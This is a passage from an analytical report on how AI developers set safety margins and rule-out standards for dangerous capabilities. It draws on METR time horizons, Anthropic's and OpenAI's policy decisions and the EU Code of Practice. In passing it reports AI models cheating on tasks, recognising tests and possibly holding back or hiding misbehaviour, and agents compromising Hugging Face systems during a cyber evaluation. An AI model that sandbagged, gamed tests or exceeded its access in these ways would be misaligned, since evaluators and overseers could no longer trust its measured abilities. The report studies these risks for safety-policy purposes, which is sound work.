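| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes from a decision about scoring, which extra tasks wouldn't settle. The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gives the lowest figure. That is a sensible way to mark a test, but a model that cheats on a task may still have been able to do it honestly.

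METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But models did worse on work that needs judgement. The models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A single time-horizon number can't represent both the success on week-long tasks and the weaker results on work that needs judgement.

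The elicitation gap is harder to estimate, since nobody knows how well a model could do until someone finds a better way to use it. Anthropic put no figure on what its 2024 tests had missed. METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest how much can depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. The model had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, but METR estimated less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its coding product. The two sets of tasks differed somewhat, but a tester who had used only Codex would have understated the model's horizon by a factor of at least about 2.7. More computing power made less difference. METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

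Some models also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. If a model held back, a developer could not tell its low score from any other low score, and would have no basis for choosing an elicitation factor of 1.5 over 15. METR found no sign that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had held back, but called its evidence weak. It was reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It warned that a future model that showed much less misbehaviour could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide it. To assess this kind of error, a developer needs evidence from outside the test, such as the model's conduct in everyday work.

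Growth is the best-measured factor. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though the horizons themselves moved a great deal. An error that affects all models equally cancels out when one compares them. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, so the growth factor is 1.8 for tests three months apart and 3.2 for tests six months apart. METR's January revision, which shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, implies a factor of about 4 over six months, so the fourfold growth in the invented example is realistic.

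Even so, growth has surprised people who study it. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. The record then was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, more than doubled that record, and by November the best models had reached about a working week.

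The same multiple of task length can also correspond to different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. A sixfold margin from 30 minutes down to 5 would therefore give almost no warning. With a sixfold margin from 40 hours down to 6.7, longer tasks are harder throughout the range, as far as the data reach.

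A developer can use these figures to replace some of the invented inputs. The relevant measurement error is the one at the trigger, where the test works fairly well, not the much larger error at 12 hours.

| Inputs, with T = 40 hours | m | e | g | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.7 hours |
| Invented example, fourfold growth | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.3 hours |
| Measured error and growth, tests six months apart | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 hours |
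| The same, with the scaffold difference as the elicitation gap | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 hours |

### Margins that developers and evaluators have tried

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a numerical safety margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model that passed the tests was supposed to stay below the threshold even if the company scaled it up sixfold. The policy also called for new tests after every fourfold increase, so growth between tests could use up a factor of 4, leaving 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 for everything else.

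In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. A company using a buffer in compute must know what a model trained with six times as much compute could do, and Anthropic did not know this. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

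The same update lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. One round had finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, and the company wanted to avoid rushed work. That is a reasonable trade, but at the current doubling time, the longer interval raises the growth factor from 1.8 to 3.2. The trigger could stay where it was only if better testing reduced the product of the other two factors by about 44%.

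Google DeepMind expresses its margin in time. Its early-warning evaluations have an alert threshold below each critical capability level, meant to trigger some time before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After the cybersecurity alert, DeepMind thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months, and planned more frequent tests and faster work on mitigations. This kind of alert allows for growth in capability, but a low reading or poor elicitation delays the alert just as it would delay the finding that a model had reached the critical level.

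METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to the full formula. METR wanted to know whether models that OpenAI might build over the next six months could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could survive on their own by acquiring resources and evading shutdown. It combined the uncertainties in the measured time horizon and its growth rate, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

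That is five times the measured 2 hours 42 minutes. Measurement error accounts for a factor of about 2.2 and growth for about 2.3, both close to the invented value of 2. METR thought most reasonable projections of the trend would stay below 20 hours, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger. It had reached the same conclusion about further development of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

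METR's reasons for that judgement show how an evaluator can connect a score to a harm. At a 20-hour horizon, a model would still fail at least half of tasks longer than that, and its horizon for 80% reliability would be only about five hours. People would therefore have to check its work. If checking takes more than a tenth of the time the work took without the model, the speed-up can't reach tenfold, however fast the model is. METR added that models usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tests.

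The projection had no explicit factor for the elicitation gap. METR tried other scaffolds, but it also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify that assurance. With the invented factor of 1.5, the worst case rises from 13.4 hours to 20.1, just above the 20 hours METR had considered.

Whether the projection held up depends on how cheating is treated. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two months after the projected date. Its time horizon was below 13 hours 25 minutes by the standard method and far above that by the other two. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend, not on a margin on the time horizon.

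METR has since turned to evidence from inside companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to examine developers' internal incidents, whether their AI agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI speeds up their research. METR's work on this speedup is relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which a doubling in the rate of AI progress can meet. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

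A margin would have simplified the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought METR's evidence showed that it already had. The top of METR's interval is 1.5 times its estimate, so a margin for measurement error alone would lower the trigger from 2 to 2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.3 times the earlier rate. That is the bottom of METR's range, so a company with that trigger would have had to act whichever reading was right. But outsiders could not easily have checked the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

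### What the EU code requires

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice already have to incorporate a "safety margin" when they decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. To make that decision, they must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, possibly combined with other metrics such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.

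The measure lists what the margin must account for, and the list closely matches the formula. Capability improvements after the assessment correspond to growth, and "under-elicitation of model evaluations" corresponds to the elicitation gap. The list also includes the historical accuracy of similar assessments. This suggests a practical way to estimate measurement error, by comparing what a developer concluded about its earlier models with what people later found those models could do.

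Unlike the formula, the Code includes the chance that people will circumvent, disable or subvert the mitigations. This makes sense because the Code's margin applies to residual risk. A decision to release a model with mitigations in place needs a factor for their failure, which a trigger for starting mitigations doesn't need.

Measure 4.1's only requirement for the size of the margin is that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a developer with a margin of 1.1 and one with a margin of 10 could each argue that it complied. The American lead standard had the same gap, but there EPA chose the numbers and a court reviewed them. Under the Code, each developer makes the first choice and must explain it. Measure 7.2 requires a report to the EU's AI Office that includes details of the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. Measure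 1.1 requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far, which gives it most of the information it needs to calculate a growth factor. Measure 4.2 requires the developer to act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

If several companies sent these reports to the AI Office, it could compare their margins for the same risk and ask why one company allowed for a doubling between tests and another allowed for none. The Code doesn't require this comparison, but it puts the necessary information in one place.

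### Where the comparison with toxicology fails

A toxicologist starts from a dose that harmed no animals in a study, whereas the developer in the example starts from a level it believes to be dangerous and has no measured curve relating capability to harm. Nobody can measure that curve by giving models with increasingly long horizons to matched groups of attackers and comparing the harm they cause. The factors m, e and g cover errors in measuring the model, not an error in T.

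That error could be larger than all the others. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths that analysts estimated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio of 33 applied to the example, 40 hours of real work would correspond to a test score of 1,320 hours, and a sixfold margin would put the trigger at 220 hours instead of 6.7. Naam's ratios depend on converting one benchmark to another, and a company's everyday research may be a poor guide to what an attacker needs. But they show that a developer could be far too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

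In biology, the developer often has no threshold T to divide. Anthropic's bacteriophage exercise gave one figure that resembles a time horizon, the time the work would have taken without the model. The graders' estimate of that time was 1.8 times as high for Mythos 5.2 as for an earlier model, and that ratio could serve as a rough growth factor. But nobody has worked out how many days would correspond to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

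A dangerous capability also lacks a clearly harmless range. In this respect it is more like a carcinogen with no safe dose than like the solvent with a harmless level. On METR's curve, the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a model has some chance of success well beyond its horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points gives a success rate of about 32% at the 6.7-hour trigger and about 10% on 40-hour tasks, though both figures are extrapolations beyond most of the data.

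A determined user can also try again, which helps with some tasks and not with others. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Attempts are therefore not independent. If they were, ten tries at 10% each would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

The biggest difference is that a factory over its limit can fit a filter and emit less, but a developer can't turn down a finished model from 10 hours to 6. It can restrict who uses the model or block certain requests, which reduces exposure, but the model keeps its abilities. A margin on a capability therefore changes when the developer must act, but it doesn't keep the activity below a set level, which Stewart's wording requires. A developer that stopped building more capable models at 6.7 hours would be following the margin-of-safety version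 literally, while one that started its mitigations there and kept building would be using the margin as an early warning.

### A rough margin against none

A defender of margins can accept all this and reply that a rough margin is still better than none. EPA's 1978 limit for lead proved ten times too lax, but it still restricted lead for thirty years.

The reply is stronger than it first looks because, under exponential growth, a large error in the margin becomes a modest error in time. The triggers in the table of inputs range from 2.1 to 6.7 hours. GPT-5 passed the lowest in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed the highest in February 2026, so a threefold disagreement amounted to six months. Models reached week-long tasks, the level of concern here, in November 2026, so any of these triggers would have given nine to fifteen months of warning. This test is lenient, since it chooses the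 level of concern with hindsight and METR changed its tasks along the way. Even so, a developer would have gained little by spending months arguing for the right factor.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar case. METR's three estimates for the model lie on both sides of 40 hours, so a developer without a margin would have had to decide how to score cheating before it knew whether to act. All three are above both 6.7 hours and the 9 hours that the log method gives, so a developer using either figure as its trigger could have acted without settling how to score cheating.

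The reply is weaker on the downsides of acting early. Mitigations that start a year early block legitimate work for a year, and if T was already too low, the margin makes the mistake worse. METR's finding that models still lack judgement suggests that the ability to do 40-hour software tasks may be less dangerous than it sounded in 2025. A developer under commercial pressure can also exploit the uncertainty, as the EPA administrator was able to do with ozone. The developer can raise T or find reasons for a smaller factor just as a model approaches the trigger. Publishing the margin doesn't prevent this, but it lets outsiders see the change.

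A margin also stops being useful once every leading model has passed the 6.7-hour trigger, because the trigger no longer distinguishes between them. The developer then needs a higher level of concern with a new trigger below it. If the next level were 1,000 hours, about half a working year, a sixfold margin would put the trigger at 167 hours. To measure that directly, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend four weeks on a single task, and repeat this for enough tasks to fit a curve. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would go from a 40-hour horizon to 167 hours in about seven and a half months.

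## What happens when a lab cannot rule out a dangerous capability?

A developer sets a margin of safety by dividing a level of concern, and in biology it often has no such level. Developers have mostly responded by shifting the burden of proof. Under a rule-out standard, a developer treats a new model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show otherwise, so an inconclusive test is a reason to act. Under a rule-in standard, the developer acts only after showing that the model is dangerous.

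Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May and which the company has since replaced, used a rule-out standard. Anthropic had to assess whether a new model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it couldn't show this, it promised, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". For a threshold in biology, that meant applying ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which block dangerous requests and protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic also had to check that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4.

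Stewart's best-available-technology version of the precautionary principle also requires mitigations by default and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to avoid them. Under Stewart's version, they must show that there is no appreciable risk. Stewart was writing about environmental regulation, so the comparison is an inference from the wording of the two rules.

A factory owner under Stewart's rule could argue that the risk is small because hardly anyone lives downstream, whereas Anthropic had to show that a capability was absent, however few people might misuse it. The factory owner also has to persuade a regulator, whose decision a court can review. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided whether the company had met its own burden, then shared the decision and the evidence with the board.

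The written requirements were demanding. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely routes to harm and was testing for all the substantial ones. Its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, even with its safety training removed and with the tools and expert prompting a realistic attacker would have. Anthropic also had to informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

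Anthropic first ran a simpler check to decide whether a model needed the full assessment. A model needed it only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. This check worked like the tonnage limits in the 1990 air pollution law, which subject a plant to regulation before anyone has determined how dangerous it is.

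Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still couldn't rule out the risk.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the biology threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it had seen some improvement on the relevant tests and expected a later model to come close. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to apply the safeguards to its next top model, even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to have to debug them in use. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it was still evaluating whether the model required the safeguards, and said it might remove them if the model did not.

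One of the main tests was an uplift trial, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The Opus 4 result was within the acceptable range, and every participant made at least one critical error, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the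 need for ASL-3.

The size of the trial supports that judgement. Anthropic gives each average with a margin, such as 63% ± 13%. The margin could be the spread among participants, a 95% margin of error or a standard error, and the table shows what each would imply for the uplift. The calculations assume nine people in each group and combine the relative errors of the two averages on a log scale.

| Model | Average score | Uplift | 95% range if ± is the spread | If ± is a 95% margin | If ± is a standard error |
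|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.8 to 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 0.9 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

For Opus 4, the range extends above 2.8 in every case. A trial this small could have shown that the uplift was acceptable only if the measured figure had been well below 2.8.

The trial also couldn't have shown that the uplift was dangerous. With the control group at 25%, even a score of 100% would have been only a fourfold uplift, short of the fivefold uplift that Anthropic considered worrying. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, the model-assisted group would have needed 105%. The trial could therefore only clear a model or leave the question open, which makes it a reasonable screen under a rule-out standard but useless under a rule-in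 standard.

The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was 27. Opus 4 also beat the average expert on a multiple-choice virology test, but the test was uninformative because Sonnet 3.7 had done the same. Some outside experts who tested Opus 4 reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

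The case of Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, shows how much judgement the standard left to the company. Anthropic used two long virology tasks with a rule-out line at 50% and a rule-in line at 80%, and a score in between called for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so neither score was low enough to rule out the capability, but Anthropic noted that both were below the rule-in line and concluded that the model didn't need ASL-3. It had other evidence, including the uplift of 1.70 and the opinion of Deloitte's experts. But the uplift trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, and on two of the three readings in the table the range extends past 2.8. A stricter reader of the policy could have put both models under ASL-3.

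Anthropic said it was "not sure" how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world, and it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimate. Most experts it surveyed agreed that hands-on laboratory skill matters, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the industry's biology tests and found no strong evidence in them that AI models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It still considered Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and did little to confirm it or rule it out.

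Few companies had even this much evidence. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 17, 2025), OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, its definition of "High" capability. It treated the model as High anyway and turned on the safeguards for that level.

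OpenAI's evidence was as mixed as Anthropic's. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests, and rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it could save a trained researcher days of work, but that a beginner would still need laboratory skills and that the model's errors could set back even people with some experience by months. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave the model ten hard questions that required searching the literature. The model answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models.

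OpenAI explained its decision by pointing to how capabilities accumulate. Its previous models had already been on the verge of High. Each new model was only slightly better than the last, so no single release appeared to cross the threshold, but the small gains could add up to crossing it. If five successive models are each 15% better than the one before, capability roughly doubles (1.15<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2). A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor never sees a reason to act. This problem matters less under a rule-out standard, because the developer has to show where the new model stands and can't rely on how little has changed.

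The two companies acted alike, but OpenAI described its caution as "chosen", while Anthropic had written the default into its policy before it tested Opus 4, which makes the default a little harder to abandon when it becomes burdensome. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence, and the magazine quotes another OpenAI speaker calling a release without them "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, recommended the classification as a model for other developers.

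### What a run of failures can prove

Neither company specified how strong the evidence must be to rule out a capability. Statistics can't settle this, but a developer can use them to identify what it has to choose and estimate roughly what that choice would require.

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task n times, independently, and fails every time. It may still have some probability p of success. A model with that probability fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

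(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded. Thirty failures with no successes therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the success rate, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 failures.

For example, when OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's cybersecurity capabilities, it built a simulated network of a small online retailer and had models try to break in and steal data, with 30 trials in each configuration. No model succeeded without being given part of the solution, so the upper bound on the unaided success rate is 10%. Thirty failures therefore can't exclude a tool that works 9.5% of the time, and an attacker with such a tool would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

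A common way of calculating confidence intervals can hide this uncertainty. OpenAI resampled the model's attempts many times and measured how much the average varied. If every attempt fails, every resample contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. OpenAI warned that its method could give intervals that were too narrow near 0%.

Anthropic's uplift trial had a smaller sample. If all ten people in a group make critical errors, the exact upper bound on the share who would avoid them is 26% at 95% confidence, and with eight people it is 31%. (The 3 ÷ n rule overstates the bound at such small numbers.) So the failure of every participant was much less reassuring than it sounds.

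A developer that wants to claim "no appreciable risk" on this kind of evidence has to name a tolerable success rate and a confidence level. The number of consecutive failures it needs depends on both:

| Highest tolerable success rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

With 30 failures, a developer that tolerates a 10% success rate and wants 95% confidence has ruled the capability out and can release the model without further safeguards. A developer that wants 99% confidence, or one that tolerates only a 1% success rate, has not ruled it out. All three could truthfully say they had applied Stewart's best-available-technology principle, because its wording specifies neither the tolerated rate nor the confidence level.

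The success rate a developer tries to rule out should depend on how many people might attempt the task. If 1,000 people tried once each, a 1% success rate would mean about 10 successes, which might be tolerable for vandalizing a website but intolerable for releasing a pathogen. If one test attempt succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate becomes about 4.7 ÷ n, so a developer would need about 470 attempts instead of 300 to show that the rate is below 1%.

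These are minimum figures because they assume that the attempts are independent and that the test resembles the real task. Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 runs on one simulated network provide little evidence about other networks. More runs also can't close the elicitation gap. If testers miss a better way of prompting the model, even 3,000 runs will only give them a precise estimate of how it performs with the weaker prompting.

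A trial that puts 300 novices in a laboratory is expensive, unlike 300 runs of an automated cyber test, and the model may be obsolete before the trial ends. So developers look for cheaper ways to rule a capability out.

### Looking for a missing skill

The easiest way to rule out a dangerous capability is to find one skill that the harm requires and the model lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) applies this method to cybersecurity. OpenAI studied past attacks that had done severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It linked one benchmark to each skill and called the passing scores "canary thresholds". OpenAI ruled out a High capability level if a model failed any of the three. If a model passed them all, OpenAI would treat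 it as High, even though the benchmarks lacked the defences and clutter of real networks and so could not confirm that it was.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High capability threshold, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

The method is transparent, but the result can depend on a small difference in scores. OpenAI had previously ruled out the dangerous capability in GPT-5.2-Codex because the model lacked operational consistency. On the benchmark linked to that skill, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Each model attempted 34 challenges three times, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which chance alone could easily produce. OpenAI's leadership also considered other evidence, but the two models may have been closer in ability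 than their different treatment suggests.

The next such decision concerned Critical, the level above High. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

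Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those before, OpenAI built a new set of 20 recent ones, and while working on them Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also turned new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on September 3 with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

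Some of the caution around Astra came from an earlier incident rather than the rule-out decision. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents, while running a cyber evaluation, compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its framework required safeguards for a model with these abilities even when only its own staff used it. A developer that waits for proof before securing such a model may have its weakest protection in place during its most dangerous tests.

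Astra's case took less than a month to resolve because experts can test a cyberattack directly. They can let the model attack a real browser on an isolated machine, and a few successful attacks confirm the capability, though hundreds of failures wouldn't rule it out. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so developers have to rely on written plans, quiz questions and harmless laboratory work. As a result, a company that can't rule out the danger usually can't confirm it either.

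### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic also started with a missing-skill test for its two thresholds on AI research. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reached the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company remotely. Anthropic would consider both thresholds ruled out if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The thresholds were easy to rule out while models couldn't do such tasks. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, too long for the test to offer much reassurance.

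Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold is whether a model can do all of a junior researcher's work, which no benchmark measures. When Anthropic announced on February 10 that Opus 4.6 fell short of it, the company wrote that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic published its sabotage report on the model because it didn't want to rely only on those assessments. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one. It had also written a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, finalized in October 2025 and reviewed by METR, as an early example of the evidence it expected to need once a model crossed the threshold (Anthropic, 2025).

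Anthropic did much of what AI R&D-4 would have required while maintaining that the model hadn't reached it. Under version 2.2, a model at that level needed the ASL-3 security measures, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2025. It also needed a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. A sabotage report includes much of the same material.

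Still, the reasoning had changed since Opus 4. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the biology threshold because the evidence was mixed, so it acted as though the model had crossed. Nine months later, when the evidence about research was hard to interpret, the company made a judgement call that the model had not crossed the threshold, and added a voluntary report. Both decisions may have been sensible, but version 2.2 never specified how confident the company had to be, so outsiders could not tell when a subjective assessment fell short of the required showing.

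### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. In the announcement, it wrote that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it often couldn't tell whether they had passed them.

Anthropic gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". The models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough for a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

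Anthropic had planned to apply safeguards when a model crossed one of its thresholds, and hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act too. A rule-out standard doesn't produce that kind of evidence. A cautious company can act because it could not show that a model is safe, but a competitor or a legislator can reasonably ask what the company has found. In the post, Anthropic conceded that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by the whole industry.

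Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies less on preset tests and more on written arguments. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that explains how its models' capabilities, the likely threats and its mitigations fit together. Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This standard is closer to Stewart's wording than the old clause was, because a developer can now argue that the risk is small even if the capability is present. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument looks like.

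For automated research, the burden of proof moved the other way. Version 3.0 treats the threshold as reached when "we determine that a model could" compress two years of AI progress into one. This is a rule-in standard, so an inconclusive result, which counted as a crossing under the old policy, no longer counts as one unless Anthropic makes that determination. The company later loosened the trigger to cover acceleration it expects, which made the forecast-based declaration of November 2026 possible.

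### Whether the standard worked

If a trigger is meant to put safeguards in place before anyone can prove they are necessary, the rule-out standard worked. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra all had stronger safeguards before their developers had established the danger. Later evidence established it in two areas. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra within a month. In biology, Anthropic concluded by September 2026 that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. By then Anthropic's safeguards had been running for sixteen months, which had given the company time to find and fix their faults. A company that had waited for that conclusion would have had no existing safeguards to build on, and a much stronger model to protect.

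The precautions seem to have been bearable, at least for the developers. Anthropic described the burden of ASL-3 on its own operations as "reasonable". Users are also affected when filters block legitimate work, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

A critic would answer that a standard that catches every strong model doesn't measure anything. In August 2025, OpenAI gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same classification as ChatGPT agent, in nearly the same words. By February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". The label no longer indicates whether one of these models is more dangerous than another, or whether any of them is dangerous. Such labels are also hard to remove. Anthropic reserved the right to lift ASL-3 from Opus 4 if further tests cleared the model, but nine months later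 the company was still working to improve the ASL-3 safeguards. Models keep improving, so a developer that can't rule out a capability this year is unlikely to rule it out in the next model. For the strongest models, the exception for proponents who can show no appreciable risk no longer has any practical effect.

This is a weak objection to the safeguards. Technology standards for water pollution apply even to paper mills on safe rivers, and nobody expects the standards to rank the mills. A rule that applies the same protections to every frontier model can likewise be worth having even if it doesn't rank the models. It would be a worse rule if it also covered weak models, but in 2025 it didn't, since Anthropic left Sonnet 4 out.

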